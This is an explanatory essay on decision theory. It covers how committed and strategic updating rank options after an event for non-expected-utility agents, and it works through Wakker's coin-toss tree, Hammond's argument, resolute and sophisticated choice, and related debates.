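# Committed and strategic updating: how unrealised branches of a decision tree bear on present preferences

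## Decision trees and preferences that do not separate across events

Committed updating and strategic updating are two rules for working out what an agent prefers once she has learned how an uncertain event turned out. They matter for agents who depart from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, in which a gamble's value is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For these agents, the value of an option can depend on what would have happened if the event had turned out differently. An agent who uses committed updating assumes that she would have stuck to her original plan in that case. An agent who uses strategic updating works out, separately for each option she now has, what her best choice would have been in that case. Wakker (1997) named the two rules in *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent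 Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*

Suppose a fair coin decides which of two menus of gambles a person will choose from. The coin lands heads, so she can never choose from the tails menu. Should that menu, or the gamble she would have picked from it, still affect what she prefers now? The obvious answer is no. An expected utility maximiser can accept that answer without any drawback, but other agents can't.

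### From a tree to a list of probabilities

Decision theorists draw problems of this kind as trees. The agent chooses at decision nodes, chance determines what happens at chance nodes, and the tips show the outcomes, which here are sums of money. Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, use the example of a firm that makes a production decision, learns whether its unit cost is high or low, and then decides how to market the product without knowing the size of the market. The tree has one marketing decision for high costs and another for low costs, and the firm will face only one of them.

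A strategy, or plan, specifies a choice for every decision node in the tree, including the nodes that the agent never reaches. Sarin and Wakker compare it to a set of instructions for an employee or other agent, complete enough that he knows what to do in every situation in the tree. So the firm's strategy covers marketing at both high and low cost, even though the firm will use only half of it.

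Once the agent has fixed a strategy, only chance is left, and she can reduce the tree to a list of outcomes with their probabilities by multiplying the probabilities along each path. If the coin has a one-half chance of leading to a gamble, and the gamble has a one-half chance of paying $100, then the path to that $100 has probability one quarter. If another path also ends in $100, she adds the two probabilities. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, define the agent's whole problem as choosing actions at the nodes to get the probability distribution she likes best among those the tree offers.

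Multiplying the probabilities across stages assumes that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to the one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities, so the agent must not care how many stages there are or when she learns each result. Decision theorists call this assumption the reduction of compound lotteries. Some of them drop it to avoid the difficulties that non-expected utility faces in decision trees, but Wakker keeps it.

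E is the event that actually happened. It leads to node 1, and everything that follows node 1 is the real branch. If E had not happened, the agent would have arrived at node 2, and everything that follows node 2 is the counterfactual branch. R is an option at node 1, C is an option at node 2, and RC is the strategy that combines them. The prior functional V ranks whole strategies before the coin lands, so V(RC) is the value at that point of planning R for node 1 and C for node 2.

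### Why expected utility makes the question disappear

With a fair coin, an expected utility maximiser values a strategy at

V(RC) = 0.5 u(R) + 0.5 u(C)

where u(R) is the expected utility of the gamble R taken by itself. Now let her compare R with some other option R' at node 1, keeping C the same:

V(RC) − V(R'C) = 0.5 [u(R) − u(R')]

C cancels because whatever she planned for tails adds the same amount to both sides, so it can't affect her preference between R and R'. It also doesn't matter whether the coin is fair. If E has probability p, the difference is p times [u(R) − u(R')], which has the same sign for every p above zero.

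The general property is separability across events, which means that the ranking of options within one event does not depend on what happens outside it. In Sarin and Wakker's formal version, E is separable when the value of the whole strategy has the form F(V_E(R), C), with F strictly increasing in V_E(R). The agent can then summarise everything inside E as one number, V_E(R), without looking outside E, and a higher number is always better. Leonard Savage made the same demand an axiom, the sure-thing principle, in his 1954 work, which gave expected utility its best-known foundation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the principle requires that if two acts have the same outcome outside E, replacing that outcome with any other shared outcome does not change how the two acts are ranked. The independence axiom is the counterpart for gambles with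 known probabilities.

Separability matters in trees because it lets an agent combine dynamic consistency with consequentialism, both of which are attractive. Dynamic consistency means that the agent carries out the plan she judged best at the start. If the firm's best plan calls for a particular campaign in the high-cost case, then the firm runs that campaign when costs turn out to be high. Consequentialism (here not the ethical doctrine of that name) means that her choice at a node depends only on the part of the tree that follows it. A consequentialist therefore chooses the same way when the same final decision appears at the end of two different trees.

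An agent with both habits can solve a tree by folding back. She starts with the last decisions, picks the best option at each, replaces the node with the value of that option, and works towards the root. She never has to think about two branches at once, which greatly reduces the work in a large tree.

Expected utility maximisers can satisfy consistency, consequentialism and reduction together, but hardly anyone else can. The argument goes back to the economist Peter Hammond, and Gul and Lantto set it out with two trees. In the first, the agent chooses between gambles p and q. In the second, she reaches that same choice with chance α and otherwise gets a third gamble r. Suppose she chooses p in the first tree. Consequentialism requires her to choose p in the second tree too, if she reaches the choice. Consistency requires that choice to match her ranking of whole strategies, so she must rank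 "p with chance α, otherwise r" above "q with chance α, otherwise r". Because this holds for any r and α, she satisfies the independence axiom. If her preferences also meet a mild continuity condition, she is an expected utility maximiser by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An agent whose preferences do not separate across events must therefore give up consistency, consequentialism or reduction.

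### Agents whose preferences do not separate

Such agents are not unusual. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers two choices that depended on how much the Dow Jones index would change between one day's close and the next. In the first problem, one option paid $25,000 whatever happened. The other paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. The second problem differed only in that both options paid nothing if the change was below 30 points.

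Only the shared outcome differs between the problems, so a separable agent chooses the same way in both. Most of the managers did not. In the first problem 68% took the sure $25,000, in the second 77% took the gamble for $75,000, and 53% made both of these choices. Among 98 Stanford students betting on a football game, a tenth of whom Tversky and Kahneman paid according to one of their choices, 46% showed the same pattern. The violation is thus common but far from universal. It is related to the Allais paradox, which Maurice Allais described in 1953, and the usual explanation is that people value turning a near-certainty into a certainty much more than improving a middling chance.

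These were one-shot choices, but the pattern also fits into a tree. In a version from Siniscalchi's *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (2010), someone draws a ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls. Balls 12 to 100 pay a fixed sum. Balls 1 to 11 lead to a decision node, where the agent, without knowing which of the eleven was drawn, chooses between $1 million for sure and a bet that pays $5 million on balls 2 to 11 and nothing on ball 1. Before the draw, she wants to take the sure million at the node if the fixed sum is $1 million, and the bet if the fixed sum is zero. Her plan for the node therefore depends on a sum she can receive only if she does not reach it.

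### The rank-dependent formula

Siniscalchi's agent has rank-dependent preferences, and Wakker uses the same theory for his main example. The agent has a utility for each outcome, just as before, but she no longer multiplies it by the bare probability. She first puts the outcomes in order from best to worst. For each one she takes the probability of getting that outcome or something better, and the probability of getting something strictly better, transforms both with a function w, and subtracts. With outcomes x₁ > x₂ > … > xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the decision weight of outcome i is

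πᵢ = w(p₁ + … + pᵢ) − w(p₁ + … + pᵢ₋₁)

and the value of the gamble is the sum of πᵢ v(xᵢ), where v is the utility function. The best outcome simply gets w(p₁). The function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, so the weights always add up to one. If w(p) = p, each weight equals the probability and the formula reduces to expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman credit John Quiggin with the idea, in a paper of 1982, and built it into their own cumulative prospect theory, which treats gains and losses separately. With no losses in play the two theories coincide.

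To put numbers to the formula, Wakker took the functions that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated for gains:

v(x) = x^0.88

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The exponents 0.88 and 0.61 are medians from an experiment with 25 graduate students, who made long series of choices between gambles and sure amounts. Tversky and Kahneman found that this form of w gave a reasonably good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Wakker's example needs only four values of w:

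| p | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w(p) | 0.291 | 0.421 | 0.568 | 1 |

Raising the chance of winning something from 50% to 75% adds 0.148 to the weight. Raising it from 75% to certainty adds 0.432, almost three times as much for the same increase in probability.

### Wakker's tree

A fair coin leads to node 1 (event E) or to node 2. At node 1 the agent has three options:

- X, an even chance of $112 or nothing
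- Y, an even chance of $100 or nothing
- Z, $40 for sure

At node 2 she has two:

- A, an even chance of $100 or nothing
- B, $40 for sure

A is therefore the same gamble as Y, and B is the same sure sum as Z. Three options at one node and two at the other give six strategies.

Take XA. The coin and then X give her $112 with probability one quarter; the coin and then A give her $100 with probability one quarter; the remaining half is the chance of nothing. The utilities are v(112) = 63.58, v(100) = 57.54 and v(0) = 0. The weight on $112 is w(0.25) = 0.291. The weight on $100 is w(0.5) − w(0.25) = 0.130. The zero takes the remaining 0.579, which contributes nothing to the sum. So

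V(XA) = 0.291 × 63.58 + 0.130 × 57.54 ≈ 26.0

The other five are calculated the same way. For comparison, the table also shows each strategy's mean payoff and its expected utility with the same v but untransformed probabilities.

| Strategy | Probability distribution | Mean payoff | Expected utility | Rank-dependent value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XA | ¼ $112, ¼ $100, ½ $0 | $53 | 30.3 | 26.0 |
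| ZB | $40 for sure | $40 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| XB | ¼ $112, ½ $40, ¼ $0 | $48 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| YA | ½ $100, ½ $0 | $50 | 28.8 | 24.2 |
| YB | ¼ $100, ½ $40, ¼ $0 | $45 | 27.2 | 23.9 |
| ZA | ¼ $100, ½ $40, ¼ $0 | $45 | 27.2 | 23.9 |

ZB comes second although it has the lowest mean payoff of the six strategies. Wakker points out that it is the only one without risk and the only one that guarantees the agent any money.

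Whether Y or Z is better at node 1 depends on the plan for node 2. Y is better if the plan is A (24.2 to 23.9), but Z is better if the plan is B (25.7 to 23.9). This is a failure of separability, since the agent cannot rank two options at the node she has reached without specifying what she would have done at the node she did not reach. In the expected utility column, Y beats Z by about 1.5 under either plan, because the plan for node 2 adds the same amount to both options.

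The reversal occurs because w is uneven. Swapping Y for Z always replaces a quarter chance of $100 and a quarter chance of nothing with a half chance of $40. Beside A, the swap cuts the total chance of nothing from a half to a quarter, which takes only 0.148 of weight off that outcome. Beside B, it cuts that chance from a quarter to zero, which takes off 0.432. The lost chance of $100 also weighs more beside B, but not by enough to offset this difference. Measured in units of V, an agent who switches to Z beside A gains 3.8 from the smaller chance of nothing and loses 4.1 from the smaller chance of $100, while beside B she gains 11.1 and loses 9.3.

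To this agent, XA is worth about $40.47 in hand, less than fifty cents more than the safe strategy ZB. If X paid $110 instead of $112, ZB would be the best plan. The reversal between Y and Z would remain, because it does not involve X. Any agent who ranks the six strategies in this order faces the same problem, even with different exponents, and Wakker says he is interested in rational choice, not empirical realism.

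Dynamic consistency and consequentialism also conflict in this tree. Before the toss, the agent's best plan is XA. But suppose she is a consequentialist and applies the same formula at each node as if the rest of the tree did not exist. At node 1, X is worth 26.7, Z 25.7 and Y 24.2, so she takes X, as planned. At node 2, B is worth 25.7 and A only 24.2, so she takes B. She therefore ends up with XB, worth 25.6, which her own earlier ranking places below XA and slightly below ZB, the plan of playing safe throughout. To carry out XA, she would have to make an odd choice when the coin lands tails. She would have to turn down $40 for an even chance of $100 because heads would have given her X, even though she prefers the $40 when she considers that choice alone.

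## Why an unrealised branch might count: resolute choice and its rivals

Would it be a mistake for the agent to turn down the $40 and carry out XA? Most of the dispute is about Hammond's argument, and the rival positions differ over which of his premises they reject.

### Hammond's argument

The argument comes from Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). In current terminology, its premises are consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction, and its conclusion is that the agent must maximise expected utility.

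Two smaller versions of Wakker's tree show what each premise contributes. Node 1 offers only X in one version and only Z in the other, while node 2 offers A and B in both. Because node 2 is the same in both versions, consequentialism requires the agent to make the same choice there. Suppose she takes B. Dynamic consistency then makes B part of her best plan in each version, so she must rank XB above XA and ZB above ZA. Reduction turns these into rankings of probability distributions over outcomes. But she ranks XA above XB. If she takes A instead, the same reasoning requires her to rank ZA above ZB, but she ranks ZB above ZA. Either way, she has to give up one of the premises or change her preferences.

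Hammond started from behaviour rather than preferences. He considered rules specifying which moves are acceptable at each node of every possible tree, and asked what can be inferred about an agent who follows them. He derived a ranking of gambles, the independence axiom and a form of the sure-thing principle, rather than assuming them.

Hammond's labels can confuse readers of his original work. As Huntley and Troffaes (2011) explain in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, his "consistency" means that an agent behaves the same way in a subtree whether or not it belongs to a larger tree. This is close to what other authors call consequentialism. Hammond's "consequentialism" means that two trees offering the same set of gambles lead to the same gambles in the end, a condition that includes reduction and much of dynamic consistency.

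Wakker notes that an agent who wants to solve decision trees by folding back must maximise expected utility even in a single, isolated choice. This is why the argument troubled people with no particular interest in sequential decisions.

### Giving up reduction or consistency

Wakker lists Grant, Kajii and Polak among the theorists who drop reduction. An agent can do this by applying the rank-dependent formula one stage at a time. At node 1 her best option is X, worth 26.7, and at node 2 it is B, worth 25.7. She treats the coin toss as a gamble between these two values and gives the better one the weight w(0.5) = 0.421. That makes XB worth 26.1 and XA only 25.3, so she plans XB and carries it out. She is consistent and consequentialist, but she values a single gamble with the same probabilities as XB at only 25.6. The difference in value makes sense if she cares about suspense or about when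 she learns things, but it is harder to defend if she cares only about the money.

An agent who drops dynamic consistency can be naive or sophisticated. A naive agent plans XA because it looks best at the start. If the coin lands tails, she considers only the options in front of her and takes B, so she ends up with XB, which she never planned. A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the last decisions, removes every plan she knows she would abandon, and is left with XB. The economist Robert Strotz described sophisticated choice in 1956, and Wakker cites Karni and Safra as its advocates for non-expected utility.

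Before the toss, XA is worth about $40.47 in hand and XB about $39.86, so both agents lose about 60 cents by their own original ranking. Foresight doesn't help the sophisticated agent because she has no decision to make before the coin lands. It would help if someone offered her $40 to walk away before the toss. The naive agent would refuse, expecting XA, and then end up with XB. The sophisticated agent would accept, since $40 beats the only plan she can rely on herself to follow. She can't get the same $40 by planning ZB, because after heads she would take X. An agent who really would take A after tails does better than either, because she refuses the $40 and has a plan worth $40.47.

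### Risk that the agent has already borne

That last agent gives up consequentialism. The standard defence of doing so is Machina's (1989) *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. He objects to Hammond's argument because consequentialism is separability applied to decision trees. Someone who violates expected utility has already rejected separability, so it is unsurprising that choosing as if she accepted it gets her into trouble.

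Machina also offered an account of why the past should matter. For an agent with non-separable preferences, a risk that she bore but that never materialised is, in words that Gul and Lantto quote, "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than in the sense of being irrelevant. Similarly, what someone ate for lunch can still affect what she wants for dinner.

The numbers in Wakker's tree show how this could work. Considered alone at node 2, B removes a 50% chance of getting nothing, which lowers that outcome's decision weight by 0.579. As part of a plan that includes X, B only cuts the chance of getting nothing from 50% to 25%, which lowers the weight by 0.148. Most of the $40's appeal at node 2 therefore comes from its certainty, and it is certain only if the agent leaves out the risk she took on with X. If she counts that as a risk she has borne, A is the better choice.

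This is a good answer to the charge that agents like her contradict themselves. It is less effective against someone who thinks reason requires separability. Such a critic can agree that the agent bore a risk and still ask why that risk should affect her choice between $40 and a gamble when she can no longer win or lose anything on the other branch. The critic might add that an uneaten lunch does not affect anyone's appetite for dinner in the way an eaten one does.

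### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, gave the name resolute choice to the practice of settling on a plan and keeping to it. In Wakker's version it has four steps:

1. List all the strategies available in the tree.
2. Calculate the probability distribution over outcomes that each strategy produces.
3. Choose the best of these distributions.
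4. Follow the strategy that produces it throughout the tree.

Reduction justifies the second step, and dynamic consistency justifies the fourth. In the example, the agent lists the six strategies, finds that XA ranks highest at 26.0, and then takes X after heads or A after tails.

McClennen's own idea was broader. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, quotes a passage from McClennen's book on how a person making decisions over time can reach "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Jaffray uses "self" to mean the part of the agent's present mind that looks after her interests at some later node. Following the original plan to the letter is only one possible arrangement, in which the earliest self gets everything it wants.

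Strotz, however, writing about choices over time without uncertainty, doubted that a plan could bind an agent who no longer wanted to follow it, unless she had some device to force her. He would expect the agent at node 2 to take the $40. If she considers node 2 alone, A is worth about $37.38 to her, so keeping to the plan costs her $2.62. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, describes a more general worry, that commitment is either redundant or irrational. The agent needs no commitment to choose A if it is the best option at node 2, and it is hard to see why she should choose it if it isn't.

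Machina's account suggests that commitment is redundant here, because once the agent considers the risk she has borne, she prefers A at node 2 and needs no willpower to choose it. This reply requires specifying exactly what she prefers at each node given the rest of the tree, and committed and strategic updating are two attempts to do so. On Jaffray's view, by contrast, her preferences at each node don't depend on the rest of the tree, but she can act against them. She still wants the $40, but she turns it down for the sake of the plan.

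Jaffray thinks the agent needs a reason to act against what she wants at the time. Karni and Safra model the agent's selves at different nodes as players in a game, each doing the best it can given what the others will do, and the result is sophisticated choice. Jaffray replies that selves are unlike ordinary players because they share one mind. They can't bluff or hide their intentions, so they should find it easier to cooperate. But he admits that they need some common goal, and that it isn't obvious why a self at one node should care what happens outside its part of the tree.

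Wakker's tree is an awkward example for a defence of resolute choice as cooperation between selves. The self at node 1 gets X under both XA and XB, so it gains nothing. The self at node 2 gets A, which it likes less than B. Only the self before the toss is better off. If resolute choice is a bargain, two of the three parties have no reason of their own to accept it. The case for cooperation is much stronger in trees where every self would gain.

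### Do these preferences lead to dominated plans?

An exchange between the philosophers Rachael Briggs and Lara Buchak centres on such trees. In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argued that people who violate the principle can end up with a dominated plan, meaning that another available plan gives a better outcome in every possible state of the world. This is a more serious charge than losing 60 cents by one's own ranking. XB is not dominated, because an agent who takes B after tails sometimes does better than one who takes A.

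Briggs was criticising Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which is related to the rank-dependent theory but uses the agent's own degrees of belief. Rhoda, the agent in the exchange, is cautious. If she has a probability p of doing at least as well as some outcome, she gives that probability the weight p².

Suppose that in the hundred-ball urn from Siniscalchi's example, the fixed sum on balls 12 to 100 is $1 million. On balls 1 to 11, Rhoda gets either a sure $1 million or a $5 million bet that loses only on ball 1. Suppose also that $1 million has a utility of 1 for her and $5 million a utility of 2. Choosing before the draw, she values the sure million at 1 and the bet at 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she takes the million. But once she knows that the ball is between 1 and 11, she values the bet at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she takes it.

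Now someone offers to tell her whether the ball is between 1 and 11 before she chooses, and adds a small bonus, worth 0.005, for listening. Sophisticated Rhoda knows that if she listens, she will take the bet whenever the choice matters. Even with the bonus, that plan is worth about 0.995, less than the sure million, so she turns down the free information and the bonus and takes the million. Yet she could have listened, kept the bonus and taken the million, which would have left her richer whichever ball came out.

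In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replied that this better plan was never available to sophisticated Rhoda. She could not choose the whole plan at any one time, because part of it was up to her later self. Briggs had anticipated this reply, and counts the plan as available because Rhoda can perform each action in it, even if she can't choose them all at one time.

Two pictures of a person underlie this disagreement. On the first, a person is a series of momentary agents who can influence one another only as they might influence other people, by offering rewards or removing options. Sophisticated choice fits this picture. Rhoda's missed bonus then resembles the outcome of a game in which two players each do the best they can and both end up worse off than necessary. Most game theorists would call this unfortunate but not irrational, because neither player made a mistake. On the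 second picture, the agent is the whole person, who acts over time and can choose an entire plan. Rhoda should then choose resolutely, and she will take the bonus and the million.

Buchak concludes that her opponents can't combine the two pictures by treating future choices as beyond Rhoda's control and then blaming her for not controlling them. This seems right, and both sides agree that a naive Rhoda is irrational. But someone who accepts the first picture may still dislike a set of preferences that makes her pay to stay ignorant, even if none of her momentary selves is to blame. Resolute choice escapes the charge altogether, and Briggs does not dispute that. The bargain between selves also makes sense here, because both the earlier and the later Rhoda prefer the million with the bonus to the million without it.

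The problem also arises without the Allais pattern or Buchak's theory. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, constructs a case from an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. His agent dislikes unknown chances, so she prefers betting on red to betting on black or on yellow. If she goes "down" at the start, she wins 100 if a coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow. Her chance of winning is one third whatever the proportions, and she also receives a tiny bonus ε. If she goes "up", she sees the coin first. She can then bet on red with no bonus, or bet with a bonus of 2ε on black after heads or on yellow after tails. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would bet on red however the coin lands, so she goes down to get the bonus. But if she went up and refused red, she would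 win in the same cases and receive twice the bonus.

### How much of the past must the agent remember?

Resolute choice is also a lot of work. An expected utility maximiser facing ten possible decision nodes with three options each can settle them one at a time, so it considers 30 options. The resolute agent has to compare whole strategies, and there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, of them. Jaffray warns that the task may be unmanageable even in medium-sized problems. Similarly, Briggs points out that the parts of Rhoda's plans have no stable values, so she can't simplify a problem by valuing the parts separately.

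In principle, the tree also extends far into the past. If risks already borne matter, today's choice of insurance policy could depend on every accident the buyer might have had and every job she might have been offered. Machina accepted that a complete analysis would include these events, but suggested that an agent may ignore those from long ago once their effect on a distant future has faded. This is a sensible working rule, but it requires some reason to think the effect does fade. Wakker follows it by considering only small trees, and leaves the wider merits of resolute choice open.

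### Positions in between

Gul and Lantto tried to keep part of consequentialism. They took Machina's remark about borne risk and asked when an agent has really borne a risk. Suppose one of her best plans at the start would give her the gamble p. She later reaches a node where p is still available and every other option was also available at the start. She has lost nothing she wanted and gained no new options, so she has no cause for disappointment or elation. Gul and Lantto require that p still be a best choice for her at that node, a condition they call weak consequentialism.

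They proved that for a dynamically consistent agent with continuous preferences who prefers better chances of better outcomes, this requirement is equivalent to a property called betweenness. An agent who satisfies betweenness and is indifferent between two gambles is also indifferent between either of them and any random mixture of the two. Expected utility maximisers satisfy betweenness, but so do some agents who violate independence, including some who show the Allais pattern.

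Betweenness is also equivalent to a limited form of folding back, which Gul and Lantto illustrate with a commuter. Suppose two plans tie for best. In one she drives if it rains and cycles if it's sunny, and in the other she takes the bus if it rains and walks if it's sunny. She should then be just as happy to drive if it rains and walk if it's sunny. The agent in Wakker's tree fails this test. If X paid about $110.16 instead of $112, XA and ZB would tie for best. The mixed plans XB and ZA should then tie with them, but XB would be worth 25.3 and ZA only 23.9. The agent also violates betweenness directly, because YB is an even mixture of the gamble A and the sure $40, yet at 23.9 it is worth less to her than either.

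So Gul and Lantto's compromise doesn't help this agent unless her preferences change, but if they do, resolute choice becomes easier to carry out. If her preferences satisfy betweenness and a somewhat stronger continuity condition, she can find a nearly best gamble through repeated rounds of expected utility calculations. Each round halves the range of sure amounts that the best gamble could be worth. For prizes between nothing and $112, seven rounds bring the range below a dollar.

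Jaffray keeps the agent's preferences as they are and instead limits how much she sacrifices at each node by following a plan. In his simple veto process, the agent first lists undominated plans, then works backwards through the tree. At each node she finds the best continuation still on the list and vetoes every plan whose continuation there is worse by more than a fixed tolerance. When she gets back to the start, she takes the best remaining plan. A stronger version also vetoes all but the best continuation after each immediate decision, which reduces the calculation needed.

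For the agent in Wakker's tree, the list is XA, XB and ZB, since each of the other three plans offers worse chances than one of these. At node 1, Z falls short of X by 1.05, and at node 2, A falls short of B by 1.49. If her tolerance is below 1.05, she vetoes both Z and A and is left with XB, like the sophisticated agent. If it is between 1.05 and 1.49, she vetoes only A, which leaves XB and ZB, and at the start she prefers ZB, the safe $40. She carries out XA only if her tolerance is 1.49 or more. The process therefore ranges from sophisticated to fully resolute choice as her tolerance rises, and at intermediate tolerances it leads to ZB, which neither a sophisticated nor a fully resolute agent would follow.

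It can also leave the agent with no plan. If she had listed only XA and ZB and had a tolerance below 1.05, her self at node 2 would veto XA and her self at node 1 would veto ZB. Jaffray suggests that she might then start again with a longer list. Adding XB would be enough here. He also considers a weaker arrangement, justifiable choice, in which each self promises only that its move will belong to some undominated plan. This protects the agent from paying to return to a position she has already been in, and from paying to avoid information. But she can still combine moves from several undominated plans into a dominated one.

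## The two rules defined and computed

Under resolute choice, the agent in Wakker's tree takes X after heads because her best plan is XA. This does not determine whether she prefers Y to Z, since neither belongs to that plan. To rank all three options, she needs an updated value V_E(R) for each option R at node 1. V ranks only whole strategies, so she has to pair R with some choice at node 2 and use the value of the resulting strategy. The two rules differ in which choice they pair with R.

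### Committed updating

Committed updating has three steps:

1. Find the best strategy before the toss, XA.
2. Keep A, its choice at the counterfactual node.
3. Value each present option R by V_E(R) = V(RA).

In the example, X gets V(XA) = 26.0, Y gets V(YA) = 24.2 and Z gets V(ZA) = 23.9. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z.

The figure for Z, 23.9, is the value, before the toss, of planning to take $40 after heads and the gamble A after tails. It therefore differs from 25.7, the value to her of $40 in hand, even though Z is $40 for sure. Both rules use values of plans, calculated before the toss, and at node 1 these values matter only for comparing options.

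According to Wakker, every paper he knew of on updating under resolute choice routinely used the committed method. In most of them, the counterfactual branch offered only one option, so there was no need to decide which to hold fixed. The only exception he found was Machina's 1989 article, along with its 1991 companion piece. Even there, most of the counterfactual decisions were trivial, because one option gave better chances of better outcomes than the other. One of Machina's trees contained a nontrivial counterfactual choice, but the agent in it didn't know about that choice.

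Wakker therefore had little published text to rely on when he described the general procedure. He took it from parts of Machina's article, especially footnote 29, and says colleagues confirmed in personal communications that it was the accepted method. So committed updating seems to have been a convention that grew out of simple cases, and nobody had defended it at length for harder ones.

### Why the committed rule must start from the best plan

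In *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022) define a rule they call resolute conditioning, under which an agent's preferences after an event depend on a baseline. The baseline fixes what she would have received if the event had not happened. To compare two options, she combines each with the baseline and asks which result she preferred at the start. Committed updating is the special case in which the baseline comes from the best plan.

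Suppose she uses some other plan as her baseline. Grant and colleagues call a plan consistent if every choice in it is best when the agent holds the rest of the plan fixed. The best plan always passes this test, since changing one part of it can't improve it. But in Wakker's tree, the safe plan ZB passes too. With B fixed at node 2, Z is worth 25.7, X 25.6 and Y 23.9, so she takes Z. With Z fixed at node 1, B is worth 25.7 and A 23.9, so she takes B. XA is better than ZB, but she would find this only by changing both choices at once.

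Grant and colleagues proved that consistent plans are always optimal exactly when the agent's preferences have a property called decomposability. For these plans, it requires that if ZB is at least as good as both XB and ZA, then it is also at least as good as XA. Savage's sure-thing principle implies decomposability, but some agents who violate the principle still satisfy decomposability. The agent in the example doesn't, so she can't just pick a consistent plan and update from it. If she started from ZB, she would rank Z above X at node 1 and carry out a plan she considers second best.

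### Strategic updating

Strategic updating has no fixed companion for the options at node 1. It values each one by

V_E(R) = max over C of V(RC)

where C ranges over everything the agent could have chosen on the counterfactual branch. In a larger tree, C is a complete list of choices for all the decision nodes on that branch.

The best companion for X is A, which gives 26.0 against 25.6 for B. The best companion for Y is also A, which gives 24.2 against 23.9 for B. The best companion for Z is B, which gives 25.7 against 23.9 for A. The agent therefore prefers X to Z and Z to Y.

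| Option at node 1 | Paired with A | Paired with B | Committed value | Strategic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Y | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Z | 23.9 | 25.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 |

The committed rule assigns each option its value in the column for A, and the strategic rule assigns it the larger number in its row. Neither requires new calculations, because the agent already had to value all six strategies to find the best one. An option's strategic value is never lower than its committed value, because A is one of the companions compared under the strategic rule. Here only Z has a strategic value higher than its committed value.

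If the coin lands tails instead, node 2 becomes the real node and node 1 the counterfactual one. Committed updating holds X fixed, which gives A 26.0 and B 25.6. Strategic updating also pairs A with X, which gives 26.0, but it pairs B with Z, which gives 25.7. Both rules rank A above B, as the original plan requires, by 0.4 under committed updating and 0.3 under strategic updating.

Theorists had long accepted that a non-separable agent's preferences after heads could depend on what she would have received after tails. Wakker added that they also depend on what she would have decided. He had made the point in the title of a talk at Caltech in March 1997, *Not only Counterfactual Outcomes, but also Counterfactual Decisions are Relevant*. A is a good choice at node 2 partly because the agent would take X at node 1, and vice versa. In his view, she can't settle either choice first and treat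 it as given while she works out the other.

Strategic updating ranks the options at node 1 as a consequentialist would, with X first, then Z, then Y. The match is a coincidence of the numbers, because at node 2 the consequentialist prefers B to A and strategic updating ranks A above B. Jaffray cites Wakker's paper for the underlying difficulty, which is that preference at a single node isn't well defined when choices at different nodes depend on each other. A theorist can define it by considering the node in isolation or by fixing the choices elsewhere in the tree, and Jaffray warns that these definitions may give different rankings.

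### Both rules choose X

Wakker's Theorem 5.1 explains why X comes first under both rules. It states that, for any set of options at node 1, an option X has the highest strategic value there if and only if there is some counterfactual choice A for which XA is an optimal strategy.

The proof takes two short steps. Suppose that XA is optimal. Then for every R and C,

V_E(X) ≥ V(XA) ≥ V(RC)

V_E(R) is one of the values V(RC), the one with the best C for R. So V_E(X) is at least as high as V_E(R), and X has the highest strategic value.

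Now suppose that X has the highest strategic value, and let A be its best companion. Then for every R and C,

V(XA) = V_E(X) ≥ V_E(R) ≥ V(RC)

No strategy beats XA, which completes the proof. Wakker assumes throughout that the best strategies exist, as they always do in a finite tree.

The proof doesn't use the rank-dependent formula or any other feature of V. It relies only on the fact that the largest number in a table is the largest of the row maxima. This makes the theorem very general, but it also means the theorem shows only that an agent who always picks the option with the highest strategic value behaves exactly like a resolute chooser. It doesn't show that strategic values correctly describe her preferences among the other options.

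Committed updating also selects X, because V(XA) is at least as high as V(RA) for every R. If no other plan ties with XA, the two rules agree on the agent's choice and can disagree only about how to rank the options she doesn't choose. With two options at a node, they must also rank them in the same order. They can disagree only if the real node has at least three options and the counterfactual node has at least two, so no tree smaller than Wakker's could produce a disagreement.

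### Why the order of the other options matters

Even if the agent takes X either way, her preference between Y and Z matters, because theories of updating are supposed to supply preferences as well as choices. Economists use preferences to predict what someone would do if the options changed. If X were not on the menu, for instance, the two rules would lead her to choose different options. Wakker adds that in game theory, whether a set of strategies forms an equilibrium depends crucially on how players update after an opponent's move.

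The rules also differ on what sure sum at node 1 the agent would find exactly as good as X. Under committed updating, she pairs every sum with A and needs about $53.63 to match X. Under strategic updating, she can pair the sum with B, and about $41.12 is enough. With no other branch to consider, X is worth about $41.86 to her.

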